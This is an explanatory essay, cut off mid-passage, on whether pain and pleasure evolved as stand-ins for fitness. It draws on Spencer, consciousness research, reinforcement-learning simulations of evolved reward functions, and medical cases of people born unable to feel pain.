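# Pain and Pleasure as Stand-ins for Death and Survival

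## What does it mean for pain and pleasure to stand in for death and survival?

Pain and pleasure are the clearest cases of feelings that are bad or good for the creature that has them. According to an idea that goes back at least to 1870, they also stand in for death and survival. An animal cannot perceive how likely it is to live and leave offspring, but it can feel a burn, thirst, or the relief of drinking. If natural selection has roughly matched such feelings to whatever tended to kill or preserve the animal's ancestors, then an animal that follows its feelings will mostly do what helps its kind survive. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers still disagree about how much of this idea is true.

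A cook touching a hot stove illustrates the idea and the different things people mean by "pain". Heat excites specialised nerve endings in the skin, which send impulses towards the spinal cord. This is nociception, the nervous system's detection of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, with or without felt pain. Circuits in the spinal cord then trigger a reflex that contracts the arm muscles and jerks the hand away. *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025) points out that the burning feeling comes after this reflex. The next day, the cook reaches around the hot plate instead of across it, a change in behaviour distinct from both the reflex and the feeling.

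*The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, a paper on reactions to radiant heat, divides the withdrawal into steps that each take time, although everything up to the burn seems to happen at once. Impulses travel along the nerve fibres, enough of them arrive in the central nervous system to trigger a response, and a command reaches the muscle.

The parts of the sequence can also occur without one another. Animals under anaesthetic still pull a limb away from heat, according to *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*. In *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023) aimed brief laser pulses of heat at the legs and feet of 15 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 people without, and asked them to rate their pain from 0 to 100. Six of the injured participants had complete injuries, with loss of both sensation and movement,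 and all six gave a 0 wherever the team took a rating. In the later of two time windows, 74 percent of the injured group showed a withdrawal reflex, against 28 percent of the uninjured. Those percentages pool complete and incomplete injuries, so the anaesthetised animals are clearer evidence that withdrawal can occur without pain. Nociception can also occur without withdrawal, since the team chose laser energies that, in earlier work, had excited nociceptive nerves without setting off the reflex.

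The standard definition of pain as a feeling comes from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), which revised it in 2020. It describes pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind that goes with actual or potential tissue damage. A note adds that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to establish that someone is in pain. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the definition requires a link with tissue damage and then lets people be in pain without one. That may be a fair criticism of the definition, but a loose link is what we would expect if pain stands in for death, since any indirect signal of harm will sometimes occur without harm and sometimes fail to occur when there is harm.

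### What an animal can perceive, and what it can't

Fitness is an organism's expected success in surviving and reproducing, which biologists measure by its contribution to later generations. Moncoucy, Dołęga and their co-authors start from the point that no organism has access to its own. Fitness depends on things like the make-up of the next generation's gene pool, or how stable the habitat will be, and no sense organ registers those. The cook with the burned hand has no reading of her prospects before and after. (Nor could she learn from the worst outcome, since the dead don't learn.)

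She has an internal state that goes up and down with some of the things that matter. Hunger is private and provides information to the animal that has it, unlike a peacock's tail, which carries information about the bird's condition to peahens and predators but not to the peacock.

Learning is a lasting change in an individual's behaviour that comes from its own experience. A reward signal is a positive or negative quantity that a learner uses to make the preceding behaviour more or less likely. It doesn't have to be felt, and can be just a number in a computer program. Valence is how good or bad a feeling is for the creature that has it. It presupposes phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like for the creature to be in its current state. A thermostat presumably lacks phenomenal consciousness, even though it responds to cold.

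People who defend the stand-in idea often describe pain and pleasure as "subjective" and "generalised" signals. "Subjective" means that the animal has access to the feeling but not to the fitness behind it. "Generalised" means that one kind of signal covers many dangers, including new ones. Our ancestors never encountered electric hobs, but we don't need an inherited rule about them, because a hot hob damages skin much as a burning branch does, and so it hurts. However, a new danger hurts only if it sets off detectors that the animal already has. Carbon monoxide, for example, can kill a sleeping person without any sense of choking.

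### Three claims

The idea is really a bundle of three claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

1. Feelings track fitness. On average, and in surroundings like those in which the species evolved, what feels bad lowers fitness and what feels good raises it.
2. Intensity follows the stakes. Intensity is how strongly good or bad a feeling is. The stakes are the fitness that a creature can expect to lose or gain depending on how it responds. So a threat to life should feel worse than a threat to a fingertip, provided that the creature can do something about both.
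3. Feelings divide into specific needs. Besides a general goodness or badness there are hunger, thirst, fear and so on, each with its own kind of lack or danger.

An animal's pain and pleasure could have some of these properties without the others. If every injury hurt equally, pain would still track harm well enough to be useful, but its intensity would not indicate how dangerous the injury was. If an animal felt the same ache whatever it lacked, it would be better off than an animal that felt none, but it would have to find out by trial and error whether to eat or drink.

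The intensity of a creature's feelings has both a range, which is the distance between the mildest and most extreme feelings it can have, and a resolution, which is how finely it distinguishes levels within that range. A creature that could feel slight discomfort and agony but nothing in between would have a wide range and poor resolution. The claim about specific needs also uses the physiological term homeostasis, which means keeping bodily quantities such as water, energy and temperature within limits that sustain life. Thirst fits that description easily, but fear of a predator doesn't obviously fit it, since a gazelle's blood chemistry may be normal when a lion appears.

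### Spencer's argument

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1920), gave the claim that feelings track fitness an early and very clear evolutionary defence. (The date is that of a late reprint. The book first came out in 1855, and the chapter on pleasures and pains was new in the second edition, whose preface is from December 1870.)

He began by observing that pains tend to occur at the extremes of an activity and pleasures in the middle. Freezing and scalding both hurt, while moderate warmth is pleasant. Starving hurts, and so does being forced to go on eating. These extremes also damage the body. From cases like these he concluded that "pains are the correlatives of actions injurious to the organism", and pleasures of actions that do it good.

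Then he argued that it could hardly be otherwise. He took pleasure to be a feeling that a creature tries to bring into consciousness and keep there, and pain to be one that it tries to get out and keep out. A kind of animal that clung to the feelings that go with injurious acts and shunned those that go with beneficial ones would soon die out. The surviving kinds must therefore be those in which, on average, agreeable feelings went with life-preserving activities. Since individuals whose feelings match better live longer and rear more young, the match should keep improving.

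It is a good argument, but it depends heavily on the qualifier "on the average", because a species can survive despite some harmful pleasures if its other advantages outweigh them. The argument also provides no rule for how strong a feeling should be, so it lends little support to the claim about intensity.

Spencer knew the obvious objection, which is that animals sometimes eat poisonous plants, or gorge themselves to death. His reply was that selection can fit feelings only to the habitat in which a type of animal evolved. Species spread into new places and their old places change, so they keep meeting plants, enemies and conditions that their ancestors never met. The individuals with the worst-fitting likes and dislikes die first, and the feelings of the survivors' descendants shift. He thought humans were the extreme case: people with inclinations suited to a wandering, hunting life now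 do monotonous work indoors. (For the human case he relied partly on the inheritance of changes acquired through use, which biologists have since given up. The core argument doesn't need it.)

The reply is plausible but a little too convenient, because anyone can defend the claim against any example of a misleading pleasure by supposing that the environment has changed. The explanation is worth little without independent evidence that the environment did change, and in a way that would produce that particular mistake.

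"Survival" is shorthand here, because selection favours reproduction, which sometimes kills the parent. Spencer also saw this. He wrote that feelings need only guide animals to acts that benefit "the race", and he gave insects as an example. The male commonly lives only until he has fathered a new generation, the female dies once she has laid her eggs, and in some species her dead shell stays behind to cover them. If such a male feels anything when he mates, which is very uncertain, the feeling may be a pleasure that leads straight to his death, and it would still be doing what selection shaped it to do. Spencer's phrase "the race" makes it sound as if selection works for the good of the species. Most biologists today would speak instead of an individual's genetic contribution to later generations. Even with that correction, Spencer's point holds that pain and pleasure stand in for fitness,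 and that survival counts only as far as it contributes to fitness.

### The modern version, and two ways to read it

Moncoucy and colleagues defend a later version of Spencer's claim. They think conscious feeling probably first served to signal "approximate adaptive value", or roughly how good or bad a bodily state or an action is for fitness. Thirst, one of their examples, signals that the body is short of water, or soon will be, and pushes the animal to drink. It grows more unpleasant the longer the animal goes without water. The animal doesn't need to know why drinking helps. Drinking feels good because, over many generations, animals that found it good survived and reproduced more.

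They add to Spencer's version that the brain systems that respond to pain and pleasure must have evolved along with those feelings, because a signal is useless unless something in the animal uses it. Animals use these systems to choose, remember and compare. One result is that they can trade one feeling off against another, as rats do when they put up with cold to get tastier food.

They also accept that feeling and fitness come apart, and sugar is their main case. A liking for sweetness presumably helped people whose ancestors seldom had calories to spare, and it now leads many of their descendants to overeat. Here, at least, the change in the environment is well documented. (The authors go further, and argue that feelings have become goals in their own right.)

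So far this leaves open whether the signal must be felt. On a modest reading, brains contain an internal signal that roughly tracks fitness, and animals act on it and learn from it, whether or not they feel it. On a strong reading, the feeling itself causes them to act and learn. The cook avoids the stove because the burn hurt, and a creature with the same reflexes but no pain would not learn to keep away as she does. Spencer's argument can't settle which reading is right. He defined pleasure as a feeling that a creature seeks, but his reasoning about survival would apply equally to unfelt states that made animals seek and avoid the right things. William James, however, later used the same match between feeling and benefit to argue that feelings must have effects.

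Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, illustrate the difference with a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but feels nothing. A zombie could register tissue damage, pull its hand away from a hot stove and even shout "ouch". But if the painfulness of pain is necessary for avoiding the stove later, a creature without it would burn itself again, and so would not behave exactly like a conscious being. Whether painfulness is necessary for this is disputed.

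Moncoucy and colleagues lean towards the strong reading, and their best evidence is pain asymbolia, a condition that typically follows damage to the brain's processing of emotion. Patients can sense where an injury is but no longer care about it. They show no distress and don't protect themselves, even from something that could do lasting damage. So detecting an injury is not enough to make someone protect themselves, and these patients lack something that normally accompanies felt badness. But the brain damage removes both the felt badness and the underlying processing, so a defender of the modest reading can say that the missing processing explains the behaviour. Moncoucy and colleagues grant that unconscious systems could in principle carry such a signal, but they doubt that evolution actually produced these abilities without feeling.

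*A valuation based theory of learning's origin and development* (Moneymaker, 2025), a speculative paper by an independent author, takes the strong reading much further. Moneymaker holds that every animal capable of learning, possibly even sponges, consciously feels pain and pleasure, because such animals have no other way to assign value to their memories. That reason fails as it stands, because a simple reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour to increase a running total of reward, uses a number to assign value to what it has done. Hardly anyone thinks such a program feels pain. An animal's ability to learn to avoid harm is therefore good evidence for the modest reading, but not yet evidence for the strong one.

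## Why would evolution give a learner its own signals of good and bad?

An animal that learns from experience needs some sign of which experiences were good and which were bad. Death would be the clearest sign that something had gone wrong, but Brian Tomasik points out in *Fitness Considerations Regarding the Suffering of Short-Lived Animals* that feedback at the moment of death would be useless, because a dying animal has no later behaviour to change. He concludes that evolution has produced no special punishment for death as such. On his account, dying often hurts because of the injuries that usually lead up to it, which also lower the fitness of animals that survive them.

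Animals can sometimes learn from another animal's death. A young monkey that watches a snake kill its sister may avoid snakes for the rest of its life. But the monkey still needs an internal signal that marks the sight as bad. Without one, it would have no reason to treat the sight differently from anything else it saw.

### A berry that kills one time in a thousand

Suppose a berry is nourishing, but each meal of it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the animal that eats it. An animal's chance of surviving 1,000 meals is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. Animals that die can't learn from the fatal meal, and survivors have had only nourishing meals, which look like strong evidence that the berry is safe.

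Now suppose that every meal of the berry also causes nausea, because all the berries contain a little poison and a few contain a lot. The animal learns by keeping a running estimate of the berry's value, and after each meal it moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards that meal's value. The estimate starts at +1, because the berry looks like others that the animal has enjoyed. The food is worth +1 and the nausea −3, so each meal is worth −2. The estimate drops to 0.4 after one meal and −0.08 after two, so the animal stops eating the berries. It has run a 0.2 percent risk of dying, compared with 63 percent for an animal that carries on for 1,000 meals.

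These numbers are invented, and the important one is the −3. The animal inherited a gut that reacts to this kind of poison and a brain that treats the reaction as something to avoid, so it didn't have to work out for itself that nausea is bad. It presumably inherited both because ancestors that had them tended to outlive those that didn't.

Selection could also produce an inborn dislike of this particular berry. Imagine that one animal in 10,000 starts life with the dislike, that offspring take after their parents, and that all the deaths come before breeding. If each of the other animals eats 1,000 meals of the berry, those with the dislike are about 2.7 times as likely to survive to breed, and they will make up half the population after about nine generations. The change is this fast only because the berry is a huge part of the diet. If each animal eats only ten of these meals in its life,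 the advantage shrinks to about 1 percent, and the same change takes about 920 generations. The dislike also protects against only one berry. Avoiding the next poisonous fruit would take another mutation and more deaths, whereas an animal with nausea can learn to avoid each new fruit after a couple of meals.

### Slow feedback and fast feedback

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen illustrates the same difficulty with a business. In the example, the only feedback a company's owner ever gets is whether it goes bankrupt. Over the years the owner makes millions or billions of decisions about things like which shop to rent, whom to hire and what to advertise. If the company fails, the owner can't tell whether the cause was the accountant, the location or a new regulation. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. Branwen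 thinks the only general solution with so little information is brute force, which means trying many companies so that good decisions will, on average, be more common among the survivors.

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and it carries less if one answer is more likely than the other. Whether an animal survives one meal of the berry carries only about 0.011 bits on average. Selection also acts on how many offspring an animal leaves, which is somewhat more informative than whether it lived or died, but still provides very little information given how many things an animal does in its life.

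Branwen describes evolution and learning as two levels of a single process. In machine learning, a "loss" is a number that measures how badly a system is doing, and training is meant to reduce it. He calls death, bankruptcy or failure to reproduce an "outer" loss. It is slow and wasteful, but it is the ground truth, because an animal that leaves no descendants has failed in evolutionary terms no matter how content it was. An "inner" loss is a quick signal that an individual can learn from during its life. It may be wrong, but the outer loss keeps it roughly accurate over the generations, as Spencer described.

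Pain and nausea, as the berry example treats them, belong to the inner level, because they arrive during life and can be mistaken. (Branwen himself puts the painfulness of pain on the outer side, as a check that an animal's own plans can't switch off.)

One of Branwen's examples is a group of computer players that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained to win capture-the-flag matches in the video game Quake. A win or loss gives only one bit of information about everything the whole team did, so learning from wins alone would have taken extremely long. The players learned instead from internal rewards for events during the match, such as captures and attacks. These rewards came often, but a player could collect plenty of them while its team lost. So the engineers kept a population of 30 players and, after sets of matches, replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones.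 The alterations included changes to the internal rewards, so selection for winning shaped the rewards that the players learned from. This is good evidence that the arrangement can work, but the engineers set it up deliberately, and it doesn't show whether animals came to work the same way.

Chess is a simpler example of what the inner signal does. Only the result counts, but Tomasik notes that a player does much better by also valuing positions along the way, for instance by treating a queen as worth more than a pawn. These values let the player judge a move long before the game ends, but they are sometimes wrong, as when a player takes a queen and is checkmated two moves later. An animal that feels good about food and bad about a small wound has similar rough values for situations that usually lead to more or fewer offspring.

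### When a fixed reflex would do as well

Still, not every animal needs to learn. A fixed reaction works as well as learning, and often better, if a danger gives the same warning in every generation and the same response is nearly always right. Pulling a hand away from something hot is one example. Learning also requires mistakes. If the first bite of a mushroom kills, no signal after the bite can help, so the animal needs an inborn disgust at the smell. Tomasik points out that short-lived animals also have less use for learning, because they have less time to apply a lesson.

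Learning is worthwhile where dangers differ from place to place or change too quickly for selection to keep up, and where the first encounter is usually survivable. It also helps where the right response depends on circumstances. A hungry animal might do well to put up with a few bee stings for a large store of honey, but a fixed rule of fleeing bees would make it miss the meal.

A learned habit can also become inborn over many generations. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 how this could happen without offspring inheriting what their parents learned. Animals that can learn the right behaviour survive where others die. Among the learners, those whose inborn tendencies are already close to the right behaviour learn it sooner and with fewer mistakes, so selection favours them. After enough generations, the animals hardly need to learn it. The berry-eaters might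 end up with an inborn dislike of the berry's taste, while nausea could still teach them to avoid other harmful fruit.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, argued that learning can make evolution much more efficient. They showed that when a creature does well only if several traits are right together, one learning trial can help the evolutionary search almost as much as producing and testing a new organism. A trial is also much quicker and uses much less energy. But Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, pointed out that in this model, the experimenters decided when a creature had found the solution and should stop searching, and a real animal has no one to do this for it.

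Batali and Grundy use the term "motivation system" for whatever in an animal evaluates how its actions affect its fitness. They argue that at least one such system must be innate. If an animal learned what to count as good, something would have to guide that learning, and if that guide were also learned, it would need a guide of its own, and so on forever. I think the argument holds for any learner that improves by evaluation, whether or not it feels the evaluation. Not much has to be innate, though, since an animal that starts out disliking only nausea and hunger can learn to dislike a smell, a place or a time of day.

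### When is a reward function a good one?

A reward function gives each situation or act a positive or negative number, which the learner learns from. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising reward also maximises a creature's fitness. In the berry example, a function that rewards food and penalises nausea is aligned, at least until the animal meets a poison that causes no nausea.

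They also define the best possible reward function, adapting an idea of the computer scientist Satinder Singh. Take a creature with a particular way of learning, put it in a particular environment, and give it a reward function *R*. As it learns, its behaviour goes through some history *h*, which depends partly on luck. Call the fitness that results *F*(*h*). The optimal reward function is then

*R*\* = the *R* that makes the expected value of *F*(*h*) as large as possible.

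Fitness appears in the formula only as the result of a whole history of learning, so the best reward function depends on how the creature learns and where it lives, as well as on what fitness consists of. A slow learner may need different rewards from a quick one in the same forest. The best function also changes over time, because other animals are part of the environment. When predators evolve to hunt differently, a reward function that served their prey well may stop working. Abrantes and colleagues see no fixed point at which this process would settle.

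Singh, with Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg, argued that rewarding a creature with fitness itself is not always best, even if the creature could perceive it. In their hungry-thirsty experiment, a simulated creature's fitness depends on eating alone, yet the best reward function for it may also value not being thirsty. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) describes an earlier study by Singh's group that searched exhaustively through a range of reward functions. There too, the reward function that worked well could differ from the one that the measure of fitness would suggest.

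Rewarding something irrelevant to fitness can still raise fitness by helping a creature learn sooner. Suppose a creature can swallow food only when it isn't thirsty, food and water are some distance apart, and the creature starts by wandering at random. It happens to drink about once every 50 steps, and after one drink in 20 it happens to reach the food and eat before it gets thirsty again. If only eating brings a reward, the creature waits about 1,000 steps on average for its first one and learns nothing until then. If relief from thirst also brings a reward, the first one comes after about 50 steps, and the creature soon learns to relieve its thirst, which it must do before it can eat.

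A creature with unlimited time wouldn't need the extra reward for relieving thirst, because it would eventually discover that drinking leads to eating, but real animals have limited time. The size of the reward also matters, since a creature that valued relief from thirst too highly might stay by the water and starve.

Muszyński and colleagues found a small example of their own in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A learning program controlled the right-hand paddle. The researchers divided the screen into three regions, behind the left paddle, between the paddles and behind the right one, and assigned each a reward of 0 or 1, which the program received when the ball was there. This gave eight possible reward functions. They trained the program on several of them at a time, dropped the worst and added new ones. When the goal was to keep each rally going as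 long as possible, the surviving function rewarded the program while the ball was between the paddles, as one would expect, but also when the ball got past the opponent, which ends the rally. When the goal was to lose, the surviving function gave no reward for anything, and a program that learns nothing already loses reliably. The team broke ties at random, so the exact winners may not mean much.

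A pleasure can be useful because it gets an animal to the next step, even if the thing it rewards does nothing for fitness directly. This complicates the claim that feelings track fitness. We shouldn't expect to infer the fitness value of drinking or play from its pleasantness alone.

### Creatures with an inborn evaluator

If selection can produce useful internal signals, we should be able to watch it happen in a simulation. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback, and built one of the first such simulations. Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to shelter in and walls to bump into.

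Each creature inherited two small neural networks, which are webs of simple units whose connection strengths, or weights, determine the output for a given input. The action network took in information about the creature's surroundings and produced a move. The evaluation network took in the same information and produced a single number rating how good the situation was. Its weights stayed fixed for the creature's whole life. If the number went up after a move, the creature became more likely to make that move in similar situations, and if it went down, less likely. These ratings could be wrong, and a creature whose evaluation network rated carnivores highly would learn to approach them.

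Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together did better than either alone at producing populations that lasted to the end of the simulation. But they reported no measures of variation or statistical tests, and they left out details needed to repeat the work, such as the learning rates. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore rebuilt the simulation as closely as they could. They ran each version 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps each time, and measured when the last creature died.

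| What the creatures had | Mean steps until the last one died |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed weights, no learning or evolution | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination of evolution and learning came first again, which supports the original result. The other results support the argument less well. Creatures that evolved without learning did worse than creatures that wandered at random, possibly because 2,000 steps gave selection little time to work. Ackley and Littman followed one population for more than three million steps. The creatures that only learned are a bigger problem for the argument. They inherited nothing, so selection had not tuned their evaluation networks, yet they outlasted the creatures with fixed weights by about 110 steps. Adding evolution gained only another 61 steps, and even that gain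 may not be due to better evaluation, because the creatures also inherited their action networks.

The design of the learner mattered more than either learning or evolution. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, creatures that learned but did not evolve lasted 1,149 steps, longer than the creatures with neural networks that did both.

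In Ackley and Littman's long run, creatures at first had to learn that plants were worth approaching, but their descendants increasingly approached them from birth, an example of the Baldwin effect. Once a creature's inborn behaviour was good enough, a bad evaluation network did it little harm, so selection no longer removed bad networks. Ackley and Littman called this shielding. If something similar happens in animals, pleasures and pains should match fitness best where the animal depends on them for learning, and drift where reflexes already produce the right behaviour.

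Batali and Grundy thought that Ackley and Littman had made the evaluation too easy. The evaluation network received the creature's health and energy as inputs, and these determined which creatures died and which reproduced in that world. The network only had to evolve to rate more of each as better. An animal's senses don't measure its chances of survival and reproduction so directly.

So they built more abstract worlds, each with 16 possible states and four possible actions, where nothing distinguished the creature's body from its surroundings. In one, a state is a row of four binary digits, such as 0111, and each action flips one of them. A state with exactly two 1s raises the creature's fitness, one with three or four 1s lowers it, and the rest have no effect. A creature in state 0111 should flip one of the 1s, but it sees only the digits, so evolution has to produce a network that evaluates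 them correctly.

In some of these worlds, but not others, evolution produced evaluators accurate enough for learning to help, and the learners outperformed creatures with purely innate behaviour. These evaluators also had systematic errors, which often made good behaviour more likely, much as a reward for drinking can help a creature whose fitness depends only on eating. The mixed results fit the later literature. Pagliuca (2023), in *Learning and evolution*, writes that after more than three decades researchers still don't agree on how learning and evolution interact. In his own experiments, combining them succeeded only under certain conditions, such as when there was noise in the learning and selection.

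### Prey that evolved to like the sight of predators

Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya, of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, have studied more directly how particular rewards evolve. In 2024 they published a simulation in which creatures evolved rewards for food and movement. There were no predators, and each creature's energy store affected whether it died or had offspring. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), Kanagawa and Doya added predators to see whether prey would evolve something like fear.

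Up to 450 prey and 50 predators move around a flat world, where prey eat food and predators eat prey. Creatures lose energy all the time, and more when they move. They may die when energy runs low or as they age, and well-fed ones are more likely to reproduce. Creatures that survive and breed leave more descendants, without the experimenters ever scoring their fitness.

At every step a prey animal receives a reward made up of four parts:

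reward = *w*(food) × food eaten + 0.01 × *w*(action) × effort + 0.1 × *w*(prey) × nearness of the closest visible prey + 0.1 × *w*(predator) × nearness of the closest visible predator.

The four *w*'s are inherited weights that start near zero, mutate slightly from parent to offspring, and can range from −10 to 10. A negative *w*(predator) makes the sight of a predator a punishment, which Kanagawa and Doya count as fear-like. Offspring inherit the weights but none of their parents' learned behaviour, so each one has to learn how to move, guided only by its rewards.

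The researchers ran the simulation five times with different random starting points, for 10.24 million steps each. In the standard version, the weight for food rose almost to its maximum in both prey and predators, although the researchers had not specified that food was good. This is the clearest evidence in these simulations that selection can build a stand-in for survival. The weight for seeing other prey also became strongly positive, and prey that liked company formed groups and were eaten less.

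Some lineages of prey evolved a fear of predators, in the form of a negative weight for seeing them, nearly always after they had evolved a liking for other prey. But more of the prey ended up with a positive weight, which made seeing a predator rewarding. These prey tended to follow predators. This could make sense because predators could see only in front of them. Kanagawa and Doya also suggest that a predator chasing other prey may have led its followers towards food. The number of offspring peaked at two very different weights, around +6 and around −10, which suggests that following predators and strongly avoiding them could both work.

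Part of the problem with fear was how the researchers defined it. The prey could see only in a 120-degree arc ahead, and the punishment depended on what they saw, so a frightened animal could end it by turning its back on a predator that was still there. Fear protected prey against predators in front of them, but not against attacks from behind. Predators also ate only about 1 percent of the prey in this version, so fear could prevent few deaths.

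When the predators had wider mouths, which made them better hunters, the prey's reward weight for seeing them became more negative. Kanagawa and Doya also tried predators whose own rewards never evolved and which remained poor hunters. Most prey then evolved fear, apparently because these predators were easy to avoid, and most also evolved a dislike of other prey. With narrow-mouthed predators, Kanagawa and Doya report that the prey's reward weight for food became negative, which is hard to make sense of. They suggest that in a safer, more crowded world the prey gained by staying in emptier areas. That might explain why prey would dislike each other, but it hardly explains why they would dislike food.

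The researchers then replaced the predators with fixed pits. Touching a pit took away 50 units of energy, and prey normally needed to keep about 10 to 20 to survive, so it often killed them at once. More than 80 percent of the creatures died this way, yet they evolved to find the sight of pits rewarding. Because most creatures stayed in the areas without pits, uneaten food piled up around the edges, and those that went there for it had more offspring, even though many of them fell in. In this case, the evolved reward tracked fitness quite well but tracked survival badly.

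These results depend heavily on which four things the experimenters allowed to be rewarding. Selection could adjust the weights but could not add new rewards, such as one for a full stomach or a clear view behind. The reward function also had no term for injury, so pain could not evolve. An evolved weight of −10 is no evidence that anything in the simulation felt afraid, though it is natural to say that the prey liked pits or feared predators.

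A penalty for touching a pit might have made little difference, because most creatures that touched one would not have lived to learn from it. A useful warning would have had to come earlier, from the sight of the pit, but selection had made that sight attractive.

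## Why does a warning of damage have to hurt?

In Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, the airman Yossarian demands to know why God created pain. He says a doorbell could have notified us of damage just as well, or a set of blue and red neon tubes in the middle of everyone's forehead. Gwern Branwen quotes this in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* and takes the question seriously. The berry example showed that a learner needs some signal of harm, but it doesn't explain why that signal should be something the animal can hardly bear, when a bell would also be a signal.

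We can't redesign a nervous system to test whether a warning of damage has to hurt, but we can study people who lack parts of the pain system because of illness, surgery or rare mutations. One research team also tried to build a warning system that doesn't hurt.

### People who feel no pain

A very small number of people have felt little or no pain since birth, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe several genetic causes in *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification*. Some people have no working copy of *SCN9A*, a gene for a channel that helps pain-sensing nerve cells fire. In others, faults in the genes *NTRK1* or *PRDM12* prevent those cells from developing properly. People with the condition can often still feel touch and sense where their limbs are.

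The paper *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl with *SCN9A* mutations. At six months, while teething, she bit her fingers and showed no distress at the injuries. Later she bit her tongue until it ulcerated, and scraped her feet while learning to walk. At four she broke a bone in her foot, but because she wasn't in pain, doctors took the redness for a skin infection and didn't X-ray the foot for weeks. By age five she had stopped biting her fingers, because adults had taught her and reasoned with her, and because the sight of blood upset her.

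*A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* lists fractures, burns and bitten tongues among the things that shorten the lives of children who can't feel pain. Mckenzie and colleagues cite a group of 35 patients with the *NTRK1* form who had 358 surgical procedures between 1990 and 2013, or about ten each. But *Novel and Novel De Novo Mutations in NTRK1* notes that these patients also can't sweat, so they easily overheat, and that some have intellectual disabilities, which makes this form a poor test of what pain does. The *SCN9A* form is a better test, although many of those patients have no sense of smell. Careful medical attention can lengthen patients' lives, according to a different paper called *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues, 2024). Most of the evidence comes from single cases, which can't show how much shorter these lives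 are on average.

Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy patients for decades, describes a worse case in his memoir *The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993). He saw the autopsy specimens of a student he calls Jane and heard her history from a neurologist at McGill University. After her car slid into a ditch, she tried to lift one of its wheels and heard something crack. She drove to the hospital, where an X-ray showed that her back was broken. A few weeks later she felt too hot in her plaster cast and tore it off. The bones healed badly, and one day when she bent over, they slid across her spinal cord and cut it. She died soon after turning twenty, of a urinary infection that had destroyed her kidneys without causing her pain.

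These histories show that pain is useful, but they don't answer Yossarian's question, because people with this condition have neither pain nor a doorbell to replace it. Jane's case is a partial exception. By the time she tore off her plaster cast, she presumably knew that her back was broken, so she had the information a doorbell would have provided. But the fracture didn't bother her, so she tore off the cast to escape the heat.

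### Feeling a little pain

Some people lack only part of the ability to feel pain. *A novel human pain insensitivity disorder caused by a point mutation* (Habib, Matsuyama and colleagues, 2017) describes an Italian family, the Marsilis, in which six members across three generations share a mutation in the gene *ZFHX2*. When they break an arm or a leg, they feel no pain or only a few seconds of it, and they can keep using the limb. They often notice burns only when they see them. Yet backache, headaches and childbirth do hurt them. The researchers injected one woman's forearm with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, and she felt intense pain that vanished within about a minute. When they pressed hard on her arm with a sharp point, she reported some pleasure.

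Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, was 66 when doctors realised that she felt little or no pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. After surgeons removed a bone at the base of her thumb, which is normally a painful operation, she took no painkiller except paracetamol and rated her pain at 0 out of 10. A year earlier she had had a hip replaced, although the worn-out joint had never hurt. She often discovered burns by smelling her own burning flesh. Two genetic changes seem to slow the breakdown of anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, and her blood contained about 70 percent more of it than other people's. She also scored 0 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire, so she may lack anxiety as a warning too.

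Cameron has two children. The oldest affected member of the Marsili family was 78 and had two daughters and three grandchildren. So people can lose much of their pain and still survive and have children. But this is weaker evidence against the value of pain than it looks, because researchers who met Cameron at 66 couldn't have met people like her who died younger. Surgeons also replaced Cameron's hip, a treatment our ancestors didn't have.

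### A glove with an alarm

Leprosy kills nerves in the cooler parts of the body, so patients often lose feeling in their hands and feet. At a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, Brand and a group of engineers tried to give them a substitute. The engineers made metal discs, smaller than a shirt button, that measured temperature and pressure. The team put several in a glove and a sock and set them to give a warning above a certain level. One engineer joked that healthy people would want the device too, since it would warn them of danger without hurting.

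The first version used something like a hearing aid, which hummed at normal pressures, buzzed at slight danger, and made a piercing noise at real danger. But a patient with a damaged hand who was turning a screwdriver too hard would dismiss the piercing noise as another false alarm and carry on, and blinking lights worked no better.

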